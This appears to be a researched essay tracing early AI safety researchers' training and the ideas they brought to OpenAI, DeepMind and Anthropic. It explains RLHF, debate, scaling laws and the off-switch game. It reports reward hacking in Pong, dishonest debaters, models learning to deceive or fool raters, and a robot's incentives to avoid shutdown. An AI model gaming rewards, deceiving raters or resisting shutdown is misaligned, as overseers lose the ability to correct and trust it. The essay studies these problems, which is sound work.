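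In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips repeatedly and land upright, although nobody had a reward formula for a backflip. It learned from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. The results with human judges come from single runs, so small differences between tasks don't mean much.

People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the program's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues put the figure at about 0.1 percent in the conference version. For an Atari game, they estimated costs of $25 for computing and $36 for human labor at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were so close, there was little to gain from reducing the feedback further.

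The timing of the feedback mattered too. The researchers tested this by replacing the human judge with software that always chose the clip with the higher true score. When all the comparisons came at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The program had found a gap in the reward model, a small case of reward hacking. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while a program learns.

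Some of the ideas in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) came from Berkeley. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used TRPO for its robot experiments and describes its method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 Berkeley framework in which a robot tries to maximize a person's reward without being told what it is. The closest predecessors came from other groups. The paper credits Akrour and colleagues with the same basic approach and Wilson and colleagues with the way of asking for comparisons. The 2017 method was new in that it worked with large neural networks and on much more complicated behavior.

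By 2019 OpenAI's safety researchers were applying the method to language. They used 5,000 human labels for continuing text in a particular style and 60,000 for summarizing, according to a summary in Geoffrey Irving's *Selected papers*. The researchers had asked the labelers only to check accuracy. The labelers preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, so the models learned to do that, which wasn't quite what the researchers wanted.

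### Paul Christiano

Christiano finished his doctorate in spring 2017, a few months before the RLHF paper. His advisor, Umesh Vazirani, works on the theory of computation, including quantum computing. In *Manipulation-resistant online learning* (2017), Christiano studied programs that learn from the feedback of many users, some of whom are dishonest.

One of his examples is an online marketplace that recommends the merchants with the best reviews. If a merchant pays for fake reviews, the program starts recommending that merchant, which follows its objective exactly but harms honest customers. His algorithms limit this damage without knowing who is honest. In the simplest case, the extra loss per user grows roughly as √(kα), where k is the number of decisions made for each user and α is the fraction of users who cheat. If k rises from 25 to 100, the extra loss per user doubles, so the loss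 per decision halves.

The marketplace has the same flaw as the robot that switches off its vision, so somebody who had worked on one would plausibly be interested in the other. But the thesis is mathematics about reviews and recommendations and doesn't deal with the alignment of advanced AI, which Christiano worked on alongside his degree. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, supported his work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and he did a small part of it as a contractor and at OpenAI. He also kept working on theory, and lists a 2018 paper with Vazirani and others on getting provably random numbers from a quantum device, published while he was leading alignment research at OpenAI.

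After leaving OpenAI in 2021, he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He then joined the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he is a senior technical adviser there. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the board's safety and security committee. He has no vote on the OpenAI company board. To avoid a conflict of interest, he has agreed to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government job.

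He therefore counts as OpenAI safety staff from 2017 to 2021. His board seat lets him influence the company's safety work but doesn't make him a member of a safety team again.

### Geoffrey Irving

Irving's doctorate was more clearly unrelated to safety. His Stanford thesis, *Methods for the physically based simulation of solids and fluids*, is about making simulated flesh, cloth and water move realistically. One chapter speeds up the simulation of a lake or sea by using small cells near the surface, where the visible detail is, and tall, thin ones below. Between 2004 and 2009 he published at least eight papers with Ron Fedkiw, a Stanford professor who has won two Academy Awards for this kind of work. According to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, he later worked at Pixar and Weta Digital and has screen credits on *Ratatouille*, *WALL•E*, *Up* and *Tintin*.

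Geoffrey Irving came to AI through Google Brain, where he helped lead a project on proving theorems with neural networks, and then ran a team called Reflection at OpenAI. In 2018 he, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method. All three count as Berkeley or Stanford alumni, although they came to safety from computer graphics, theoretical computer science and biophysics, respectively.

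Irving also hired Beth Barnes, who tested debate on people. He told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that in her tests, two debaters argued about the answer to a physics problem before a judge who hadn't seen it. Barnes found and fixed several flaws in the rules, but a dishonest debater could still build an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. The honest debater could only say that something was probably wrong, and the liar could reply that an opponent who knew of a mistake should be able to point to it. Irving says there is still no good solution.

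Irving and Amodei disagreed about alignment in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behavior to keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving thought that training data from models at or below human level might reveal little about a superintelligent one. He later saw a small version of the problem at DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment Team. One of the team's models had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but it readily wrote racist poems after the team taught it to write poetry.

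Irving left DeepMind to become chief scientist of the UK's AI safety institute. Christiano was at its much smaller American counterpart. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. In 2026 Irving moved back to the Bay Area to help found Resolution, a nonprofit with a base in Berkeley that hopes to have 40 to 80 people within two years. Its founders chose not to join a lab, partly because they think the labs' safety research relies on too few approaches.

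### DeepMind's team in London

DeepMind had a larger group than OpenAI in 2017, and its members had taken different career paths. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) lists eight authors, all at DeepMind. They built simple computer games in which a program can do something unsafe, such as gaming its reward or causing side effects. Each game has a hidden score for the behavior the designers want, so researchers can see when a program earns a high reward by behaving badly. Several of the games test for problems described in the 2016 paper.

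None of the eight is known to have earned a doctorate or held a postdoc at Berkeley or Stanford. At least two had ties to the Australian National University. Leike did his doctorate there under Marcus Hutter, who developed a mathematical theory of an ideal, all-purpose learning program. Tom Everitt still listed the university as an affiliation alongside DeepMind.

Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was a senior supporter of the group. He had commented on a draft of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and co-wrote the RLHF and gridworlds papers. Victoria Krakovna was active in the safety community before she joined DeepMind. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, published on the Future of Life Institute's website, Krakovna (2016) welcomed the five problems in *Concrete Problems* as a milestone.

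In 2018 Leike, Legg, Everitt, Martic and two others published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which set out a long-term plan for alignment centered on learning a reward from people. Leike brought that plan to OpenAI in 2021 and moved to Anthropic in 2024.

OpenAI's safety team in mid-2017 was Amodei and Christiano, both alumni. Adding DeepMind's eight gridworlds authors gives ten people, of whom two are known alumni, so the share falls from 100 percent to about 20 percent. The lower figure is rough, since some of the eight may have spent little time on safety, but it is probably closer to the true share among early safety staff at the two labs than any figure based on OpenAI alone.

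### Alumni who had studied safety

The papers of 2016 and 2017 have ten different authors. Four of them (Amodei, Christiano, Schulman and Steinhardt) are alumni. Only Steinhardt's university research was clearly about safety. In *Jacob Steinhardt*, he describes his work at Stanford under Percy Liang as designing learning algorithms that are reliable and easy for people to reason about, including ones with proven defenses against attackers. He went to OpenAI as a postdoc after his doctorate and then joined Berkeley's faculty. Christiano's thesis is a borderline case. If it counts, two of the four did safety research at university, and both were still students in 2016.

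Even these two did some of their thinking about AI safety outside their degrees, in informal posts that both wrote before 2016. Amodei and colleagues credited those posts with inspiring parts of their paper. Berkeley and Stanford had trained them in computer science and given them enough freedom to pursue a subject that few professors were teaching.

Neither university could easily have supplied many safety specialists that early. CHAI opened only in 2016, so a student who began a doctorate there in its first year would normally have finished in 2021 or 2022. Among the early researchers, Everitt, who was studying in Canberra, probably did the doctoral work most directly about safety. He had written with Krakovna, Orseau and Legg about what happens when a program learns from a corrupted reward signal.

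## Where Anthropic's first researchers had studied, 2021 to 2022

Dario Amodei was the only physicist on OpenAI's two-person safety team in 2017. When he started Anthropic in January 2021, he was one of three physicists among its seven founders. The other four had no doctorate, so none of the founders had one in computer science or statistics.

Anthropic has seven or eight co-founders, depending on whether Ben Mann is counted. Mann worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI and has been at Anthropic since it opened. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, a company owned by Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other co-founders will hold just over half of the shareholder votes. Mann is not one of the seven. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, found a footnote that describes him as "often referred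 to as a co-founder". A spokesperson said it was still fair to call him one.

| Founder | Highest degree | Field | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Doctorate, Princeton | Physics | Stanford (postdoc) |
| Jared Kaplan | Doctorate, Harvard, 2009 | Physics | Stanford (postdoc) |
| Sam McCandlish | Doctorate, Stanford, 2017 | Physics | Stanford (doctorate) |
| Tom Brown | Master's, MIT | Computer science and brain science | Neither |
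| Daniela Amodei | Bachelor's, UC Santa Cruz | English literature | Neither |
| Jack Clark | Bachelor's, East Anglia | English literature and creative writing | Neither |
| Chris Olah | None | None | Neither |

Three of the seven founders (43 percent) had been PhD students or postdocs at Stanford, and none at Berkeley. If Mann is included, Stanford's share is at least three of eight. McCandlish earned his doctorate at Stanford, while Amodei and Kaplan were postdocs. Kaplan worked both at the university and at SLAC, the national physics laboratory it runs.

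### The authors of the first alignment paper

In Anthropic's first alignment paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) looked for simple ways to make a language model helpful, honest and harmless. The founders alone would be a small and unusual sample of Anthropic's researchers, but the paper has 22 authors, including every founder except Daniela Amodei. The education of seven of the 22 is known.

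| Training | Authors | Stanford | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Henighan | 2 of 4 (50 percent) | 0 of 4 |
| Postdoc | Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish | 2 of 3 (67 percent) | 0 of 3 |
| No doctorate | Brown, Clark, Olah | None | None |
| Not checked | The other 15 | Unknown | Unknown |

The doctorate and postdoc rows overlap because postdocs already have doctorates. None of the seven is known to have dropped out of a doctorate at either university.

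Stanford supplied at least four of the 22 authors, or 18 percent, two as PhD students and two as postdocs. Its share would be 86 percent if all 15 unchecked authors came from Stanford, and Berkeley's would be 68 percent if they all came from Berkeley. Neither extreme is at all likely, but the range is too wide to show which university supplied more of the team. Stanford's 57 percent share of the seven known authors isn't a good estimate, because six of the seven are founders.

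Two of the authors not yet checked could affect the comparison. Jackson Kernion, who helped improve the paper's tests, would be the first confirmed Berkeley alumnus on the list if he took or began a philosophy doctorate there. Deep Ganguli, who ran experiments on toxic language, would count toward Stanford if he studied or was a postdoc there, but not if he only held a staff job.

The paper's author list is also a poor guide to who was on a safety team, because it matches the young company's technical staff more closely than a separate alignment group. Much of Anthropic's technical staff helped build the system that trained the models, and several of those engineers are authors. Amodei, Olah and Clark contributed only expertise and advice.

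### Physicists from Stanford and elsewhere

Three of the paper's four confirmed Stanford alumni trained there as physicists. McCandlish wrote his thesis, *Depth Perception in Holography*, under Eva Silverstein, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Samuel Russel McCandlish*. In physics, holography is the idea that a theory with gravity in a region of space can be equivalent to a theory without gravity on that region's boundary. Kaplan had written his thesis, *Aspects of holography*, at Harvard under Nima Arkani-Hamed.

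Both men came to AI from physics. Just before he enrolled at Stanford, McCandlish listed string theory, gravity and the early universe among his interests in a US government fellowship profile (OSTI, *Samuel Russel McCandlish*, 2012). Kaplan spent the first 15 years of his career as a theoretical physicist, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*. He became a professor at Johns Hopkins University in 2012 and joined OpenAI in 2019.

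McCandlish went from Stanford to a postdoc at Boston University and then to OpenAI's safety team. There he built a group to study how machine learning changes with scale, according to The Org's *Sam McCandlish*.

The evidence that Henighan studied at Stanford is weaker. According to LLMpeople, an online directory of AI researchers, he earned a physics doctorate there, then worked as an engineer at Beehive AI and researched scaling at OpenAI. But the directory's Anthropic roster wrongly includes the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and others who only wrote papers with the company's staff. Without Henighan, Stanford would have three confirmed authors, of whom only McCandlish has a Stanford doctorate.

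Anthropic also hired physicists from elsewhere. LLMpeople's *Anthropic* lists Sheer El-Showk, a former research fellow at the physics laboratory CERN, and Sandipan Kundu, a former postdoc at Johns Hopkins. Neither was an author of the 2021 paper. Johns Hopkins is Kaplan's university, so some of the physicists may have come through his contacts in the field rather than through Stanford.

The confirmed Stanford alumni came through physics and, in Amodei's case, a medical school postdoc. Most of the Stanford computer scientists who worked on evaluation and alignment came later. The claim that Berkeley's alumni came through philosophy is unconfirmed and rests on Kernion alone.

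### The scaling law

Physicists are used to systems with too many parts to follow one by one. A gas has an enormous number of molecules, but a short formula links its pressure, volume and temperature. A large neural network has billions of parameters, and the physicists at OpenAI looked for a similar formula.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured how well each predicted text. They used the loss, L, which is zero for a perfect prediction. It is the same logarithmic penalty that Christiano and colleagues had used for predicted choices, applied here to the next token and averaged over many tokens.

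When the size of the model suits the available compute and there is plenty of data, the loss follows a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the compute used in training, measured in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day. The constant C₀, which the researchers fitted to their results, is about 310 million petaflop-days.

For a model trained with 1 petaflop-day of compute, the formula predicts a loss of 310,000,000^0.050, or about 2.66. With 10 petaflop-days, the predicted loss is 31,000,000^0.050, or about 2.37. From any starting point, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the predicted loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11 percent.

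Cutting the loss by 11 percent, from 2.66 to 2.37, raises the typical probability given to the right token from 7.0 percent (e^−2.66) to 9.4 percent. At this rate, halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times.

The law was useful because it was so regular. It is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and it held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. A lab could fit the line to small, cheap training runs and predict roughly how well a much larger model would do before paying to train it. The details of the network's design mattered surprisingly little. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. Many machine learning researchers worked on those details, and researchers from a field where people routinely ignore them may have found it easier to set them aside.

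Later research contradicted some of the 2020 results. Kaplan and his co-authors advised labs to use most of any extra compute to train bigger models. By their formulas, a lab with ten times as much compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that model size and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each.

### Scaling applied to alignment

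Lower loss means only that a model predicts text better, so Anthropic's researchers had to test separately whether it was honest or harmless. They used a method they had brought from research on scaling laws. Askell and colleagues trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before, and checked whether simple alignment methods worked better or worse as the models grew.

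The simplest method was a prompt, which is text placed before the user's question. Kaplan and Catherine Olsson wrote a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 fictional conversations with a well-behaved assistant. With this prompt, larger models chose better answers on tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It made small models worse at other tasks, such as writing code, but large models did about as well with it as without it.

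The researchers also compared two ways of learning from people. In imitation learning, a model trains on examples of good answers. In preference modeling, it learns to score better answers above worse ones, as the reward model does in RLHF. Preference modeling did much better than imitation learning when answers ranged from poor to excellent, as summaries do. The two did about equally well when answers were either right or wrong, such as programs judged by whether they pass their tests.

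This result supported using RLHF for open-ended conversation, where answers usually differ by degrees. Because human comparisons are expensive, the team first trained its preference models on public data, such as votes on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer websites. The models then needed fewer human comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

Three of the four Stanford alumni were central to this work. Kaplan conceived and led the project, McCandlish led the initial training of the language models, and Henighan managed the computing cluster. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who had worked on OpenAI's policy team, developed the definition of alignment as being helpful, honest and harmless.

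The same comparisons could help a lab that only wanted more capable models, a point acknowledged in the paper. This makes it hard to decide whether someone like McCandlish, who led pretraining, was on a safety team in 2021. He counts if the test is the project's stated purpose, but probably not if it is his daily work.

### The first interpretability researchers

Anthropic's interpretability work had a different origin, in similar research that Olah had done at Google Brain and then led at OpenAI. NeuronFeed's *Chris Olah* also credits him as a co-founder of Distill, a journal devoted to clear explanations of machine learning. He treats a trained network rather like a program whose source code is missing, and tries to work out the steps it performs.

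The team's first long paper came out in December 2021, the same month as the alignment paper. Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson did the core research, and Olah was the senior author. They studied small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. These had at most two layers, so they could be analyzed largely by hand.

One mechanism they found, a part of the network called an induction head, copies patterns from earlier in a text. If "Eva Silverstein" has already appeared and "Eva" appears again, the induction head locates the word that followed the earlier "Eva" and raises the probability that the model predicts "Silverstein" next.

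This work didn't require a doctorate in machine learning. Olah has no degree. Elhage had built systems software at Ksplice and at Stripe, a payments company. LLMpeople lists mathematics at Cambridge for Nanda, and no doctorate. Henighan, who helped with the paper's infrastructure and later worked on interpretability full-time, is the only one of these early contributors with a known link to Stanford. Elhage's and Olsson's degrees are among the 15 that were not checked. On this evidence, the team drew much more on Olah's earlier groups at two companies than on any Berkeley or Stanford lab.

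### OpenAI as the common employer

More of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI than from any one university. The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026) describes all seven as former OpenAI employees, and Palazzolo, in *Anthropic*, dates their departures to 2020. By comparison, 43 percent of the founders had been at Stanford.

At least nine of the 22 authors had worked at OpenAI: the six founders on the list, plus Mann, Askell and Henighan. All four confirmed Stanford alumni are among those nine.

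Google Brain, where Amodei, Olah and Brown had all worked, played a smaller part. According to The Org's *Tom Brown*, Brown worked there in a group that designed attacks on machine learning systems and defenses against them. Amodei had already written safety papers with Olah and with Brown, so some of the founders had known each other's work for years.

Anthropic began as a group of people leaving OpenAI, so a 100 percent share from that company is unsurprising. Their shared projects are better evidence of why these particular people left together. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" had ten authors, five of whom (Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan, Brown and Amodei) moved to Anthropic. According to the Hertz Foundation, Amodei had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 as well as several teams on long-term safety, including research on interpretability and on teaching models human values. Anthropic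 took up both of these safety subjects in its first year.

There is little sign that any of the founders had met earlier at Stanford. Kaplan took up his post at Johns Hopkins in 2012, the same year McCandlish was preparing to start at Stanford.

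## Students of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016 to 2026

Doctoral students at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) could study AI safety for their degrees, whereas Anthropic's physicists mostly learned about it on the job. CHAI's directory lists the supervising professors of eight former doctoral students. Seven worked under Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan or Pieter Abbeel, and some worked under two or all three.

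Russell was already well known for co-writing *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that more than 1,300 universities use, when he opened the center in 2016. CHAI's founding idea is that a machine should pursue what people want while remaining unsure what that is. In classical AI, by contrast, people give the machine an objective and it pursues that objective as well as it can.

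### The off-switch game

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his three advisors, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, asked what kind of robot would leave its off switch alone.

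The game has one robot and one human. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass the switch, which brings the human some benefit or harm, U.
- It can tell the human its plan and wait, so that she either allows the plan or presses the switch.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The robot's only goal is to make the outcome as good as possible for the human, but it doesn't know U. The human can't write down a formula for what she wants, but she can tell whether a particular plan is good. In the simplest version, she is never wrong about this.

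Suppose the robot is about to throw away the papers on its owner's desk. It thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they are junk, in which case clearing them is worth 10 to her. There is a 20 percent chance that one of them matters, in which case clearing them costs her 30. The robot's choices then have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
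- Waiting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting wins because the owner presses the switch only when the plan would hurt her. The robot loses nothing it wanted when she does. In general, the gain from waiting over the next best choice is

Δ = min(E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0))

The first quantity is the expected benefit from cases where the plan is good, here 8. The second is the expected harm from cases where it is bad, here 6. The smaller is 6, which equals the difference between 8 and 2. Neither quantity can be negative, so if the owner never errs, the robot never has a reason to disable the switch.

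This result requires the owner's choice to carry information about U; uncertainty alone isn't enough. If lightning triggered the switch half the time, whatever the papers were, waiting would be worth half of 2, or 1, and the robot would do better to act at once. Earlier work by Nate Soares and others had approached the problem by adjusting the robot's objective, which at best made the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and turning itself off.

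### When the robot stops deferring

The result weakens if the robot is confident and the human makes mistakes. The table uses the same desk example. In the last column, the owner gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the papers are junk | Act at once | Wait, owner never errs | Wait, owner errs 10 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 2 | 8 | 6.6 |
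| 99 percent | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100 percent | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The robot that is 80 percent sure should still wait, even if the owner were wrong up to about 43 percent of the time. The robot that is 99 percent sure should wait only if she is wrong less than about 3 percent of the time. This owner is wrong more often than that, so the second robot does better by clearing the desk without asking.

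That isn't always a flaw. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows where to go and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

A fixed error rate also underrates the human, since people tend to take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this by giving the human a probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)) of allowing the plan, where a larger β means more erratic choices. If β is 5, the owner wrongly saves junk about 12 percent of the time but lets the robot destroy an important paper only 0.25 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 7.0 to the robot that is 80 percent sure.

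In the team's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so a designer can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more likely to wait but less able to pick good plans, and the loss grew when it had more plans to choose from.

The calculations assumed a bell curve for the robot's beliefs and the formula above for human errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that both assumptions are typically unrealistic. It extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors, with the robot's choice depending on only five statistics.

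Learning also removes uncertainty, which is more troubling. A robot that has watched its owner for years may be 99 percent sure what she wants, and if it is wrong, it will keep going when she tells it to stop. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a programmer's error in the set of rewards the robot considers can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

The original game also assumes the human knows exactly how good the plan is. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption. Even with a perfectly rational human, the robot then sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, because it may have seen something she hasn't.

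The game explains well why a machine might accept correction, but it models only one move and assumes the designer can set the robot's beliefs directly. No one can do that with a language model, for example by setting its uncertainty about its user to 20 percent.

### Where the doctoral students went

The alumni section of CHAI's directory has 15 former doctoral students.

| Employer in the directory | Former doctoral students | Number |
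|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or Google DeepMind | Rohin Shah, Michael Dennis, Sam Toyer, Olivia Watkins | 4 |
| Universities | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Jaime Fernandez Fisac (Princeton) | 3 |
| Nonprofits | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Daniel Filan (MATS), Lawrence Chan (METR) | 5 |
| Other companies | Smitha Milli (Meta), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) | 3 |

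Of the graduates, 27 percent went to the frontier labs and 13 percent to the labs' safety teams, since only Shah's and Toyer's entries list a safety team. Nobody on the list was at Anthropic. More of these students went to nonprofits than to the labs, but several of the nonprofits do safety research. Chan joined METR with his doctorate unfinished, so he is counted separately, among people who began a degree.

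Toyer took the most direct path from CHAI to a safety job. He studied under Russell from 2018 to 2024 and was interested in agents that infer people's preferences and act on them, according to CHAI's *Sam Toyer*. He then joined OpenAI's model safety team. Watkins also went to OpenAI, after a doctorate under Abbeel and Trevor Darrell on better ways for people to supervise AI agents, but her entry doesn't name a team. Dennis, now at Google DeepMind, works on automatically generating training environments so that agents learn from harder and more varied tasks. That could make agents more reliable, but it is closer to general reinforcement learning than to safety work.

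The directory is partly out of date. Hadfield-Menell's entry still describes him as about to start at MIT in July 2021, and Kurutach's lists him at Cruise, although General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. The directory lists Filan among the alumni, but his biography describes him as a current student.

It also leaves some graduates out of the alumni section. Scott Emmons, who earned his doctorate under Russell and became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, is listed among the affiliates. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) names two others who finished that year: Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and Paria Rashidinejad, who stayed at Berkeley as a postdoc. With all three added, five of 18 people (28 percent) went to a lab. The safety-team share becomes 11 percent, or 17 percent if Emmons is on such a team, which is likely given his alignment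 research.

The directory still lists Erik Jenner, Micah Carroll, Johannes Treutlein and Cassidy Laidlaw as students. All four started between 2020 and 2022, and any later jobs are unconfirmed. The lab share would be 23 percent if none of them went to labs and 41 percent, or nine of 22, if all four did.

The labs became a more common destination over time. Only one of the seven doctoral students who left by 2021, Shah, is at a lab, compared with three of the eight who left from 2022 to 2024. The second group includes Bajcsy and Rashidinejad and leaves out people without a clear date. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the growth in the labs' hiring after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

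Five of the 15 people on CHAI's list had started at Berkeley before the center existed, Sadigh as early as 2012, so CHAI wasn't responsible for all of their training. Some of the 15 earned doctorates outside computer science, including Gates in neuroscience and Gilbert in machine ethics and epistemology.

### Alex Turner and the other postdocs

Of the three people in the alumni section who came to CHAI after a doctorate elsewhere, only Alex Turner joined a lab's safety team. He was a research fellow, CHAI's usual title for a postdoc, in 2022 and 2023, and then went to Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, which Geoffrey Irving had led. Karthika Mohan became a professor at Oregon State, and Erdem Biyik, who did his doctorate at Stanford under Sadigh, became a professor at the University of Southern California.

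Turner had first come to CHAI as an intern during his doctorate at Oregon State. He had proposed a way to prevent side effects without listing them all, by having an agent do its task while keeping its ability to do other tasks roughly unchanged. A cleaning robot that smashes a vase can no longer do anything that needs the vase, so the method would discourage smashing it even if nobody had mentioned vases. As a fellow, he switched to studying how the rewards used in training shape the values that form inside a network.

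Turner counts toward Berkeley as a postdoc, but Oregon State trained him, and he was already working on safety there.

### Rohin Shah's path to DeepMind

Shah began his doctorate in 2014 in program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a description of what it should do. According to Machine Ethics' *Pages tagged*, he became convinced that building safe, aligned AI was more important and moved to CHAI at the start of his fourth year. He also wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly guide to new research in the field.

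At CHAI, Shah worked on systems that can help a person without knowing at first what the person wants. According to CHAI's page *Rohin Shah*, he looked for ways to specify good behavior without reward functions or much human effort. One was an algorithm that infers preferences from the state of the world. If a vase is still standing in a busy room, people have probably avoided knocking it over, so a robot can guess that they want it intact.

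Shah finished in 2020 and joined DeepMind's technical AGI safety team. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him in December 2025, he was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. He and Farquhar wrote the July 2026 summary of the team's work.

In the interview, Shah said that catastrophic misalignment probably won't happen and that the ordinary methods the labs already use will probably be enough to prevent it. He accepts that training could easily teach a model to deceive people. But he expects companies to train models on tasks that last a week or a month at most, so a model would most naturally learn to cheat for a high score within that time. Taking over the world would require much longer-term goals. Short-term cheating might still generalize into such goals, which is one reason he thinks the problem deserves a lot of work.

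He also expects many of the difficulties to show up early enough for researchers to practice on them. He takes little comfort from how well current models behave, because his original worry was about models too capable for people to oversee, and he thinks today's models aren't that capable yet.

In a passage quoted in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah says his team usually plans for problems between three months and five years away. By contrast, CHAI's stated standard, in Russell's 2023 report, is that it must be possible to prove that a system will work in a wide range of situations, including unexpected ones, and not enough for it to seem to work. A team that has to protect the next version of Gemini can't wait for such a proof, and much of the disagreement between the two approaches is over whether it can do without one.

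### Dragan's move and her students

Dragan's research began with robots. Her Berkeley group, the InterACT Lab, studies how machines can work with and around people. She also worked at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. By 2024 she headed AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, overseeing Shah's team. According to her biography on Underline, a website for academic talks, she is on leave from Berkeley.

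Dragan sees her new job as a continuation of the old one. In a July 2025 talk, *What to optimize for*, she recalled an intuition from graduate school that what a machine should optimize is a deeper and harder question than how to optimize it. Her lab studied that question for robots and virtual assistants, and she now works on it for Gemini.

Anca Dragan's reasons for working on safety were unusual for someone overseeing an AGI safety team. In the Future of Life Institute profile *Anca Dragan*, from her time as a Berkeley professor, she was highly skeptical that current progress would lead to general AI soon. She worried instead that capable systems could have catastrophic side effects even if they were narrow.

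There is little sign that Anca Dragan's students followed her to Google DeepMind. The Center for Human-Compatible AI directory lists her as a supervisor of three former doctoral students, Hadfield-Menell, Fisac and Chan, none of whom is at Google DeepMind. Shah had been there for about three years when she took charge, and Emmons was Russell's student. By contrast, two of Abbeel's students joined him at OpenAI within months of his move there in 2016.

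### Assistance games and the labs' methods

The off-switch game is a small case of what researchers now usually call an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had defined this more general problem a few months earlier. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The reward depends on the situation s, the person's action a_H, the machine's action a_R, and θ, a description of the goal that only the person knows at the start.

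As a player, the person therefore has a reason to teach. Someone who wants a robot to learn where the cups go should put one away slowly and in plain sight, even if that isn't the fastest way to tidy up. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that acting as if alone is not the person's best strategy in these games. The machine also has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction.

This idea arguably reached the labs early. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) described its method, now known as RLHF, as a special case of the Berkeley framework, and RLHF later became standard. Dragan and Shah then took senior safety jobs at Google DeepMind after years of working on how machines can learn what people want.

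The argument from RLHF is weaker than it looks, because a model trained with ordinary RLHF has no incentive to remain uncertain about what its user wants. That uncertainty is why the robot waited in the off-switch game. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF for this reason. It adds that RLHF discourages a model from asking clarifying questions and can reward it for fooling the people who rate its answers. Russell and Dragan are co-authors.

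Google DeepMind's current safety work also looks quite different from an assistance game. Its monitors, probes and honeypots are meant to catch a model that may already have the wrong goals, whereas an assistance game is meant to produce a machine that seeks correction from the start. The team also studies debate, which came from OpenAI.

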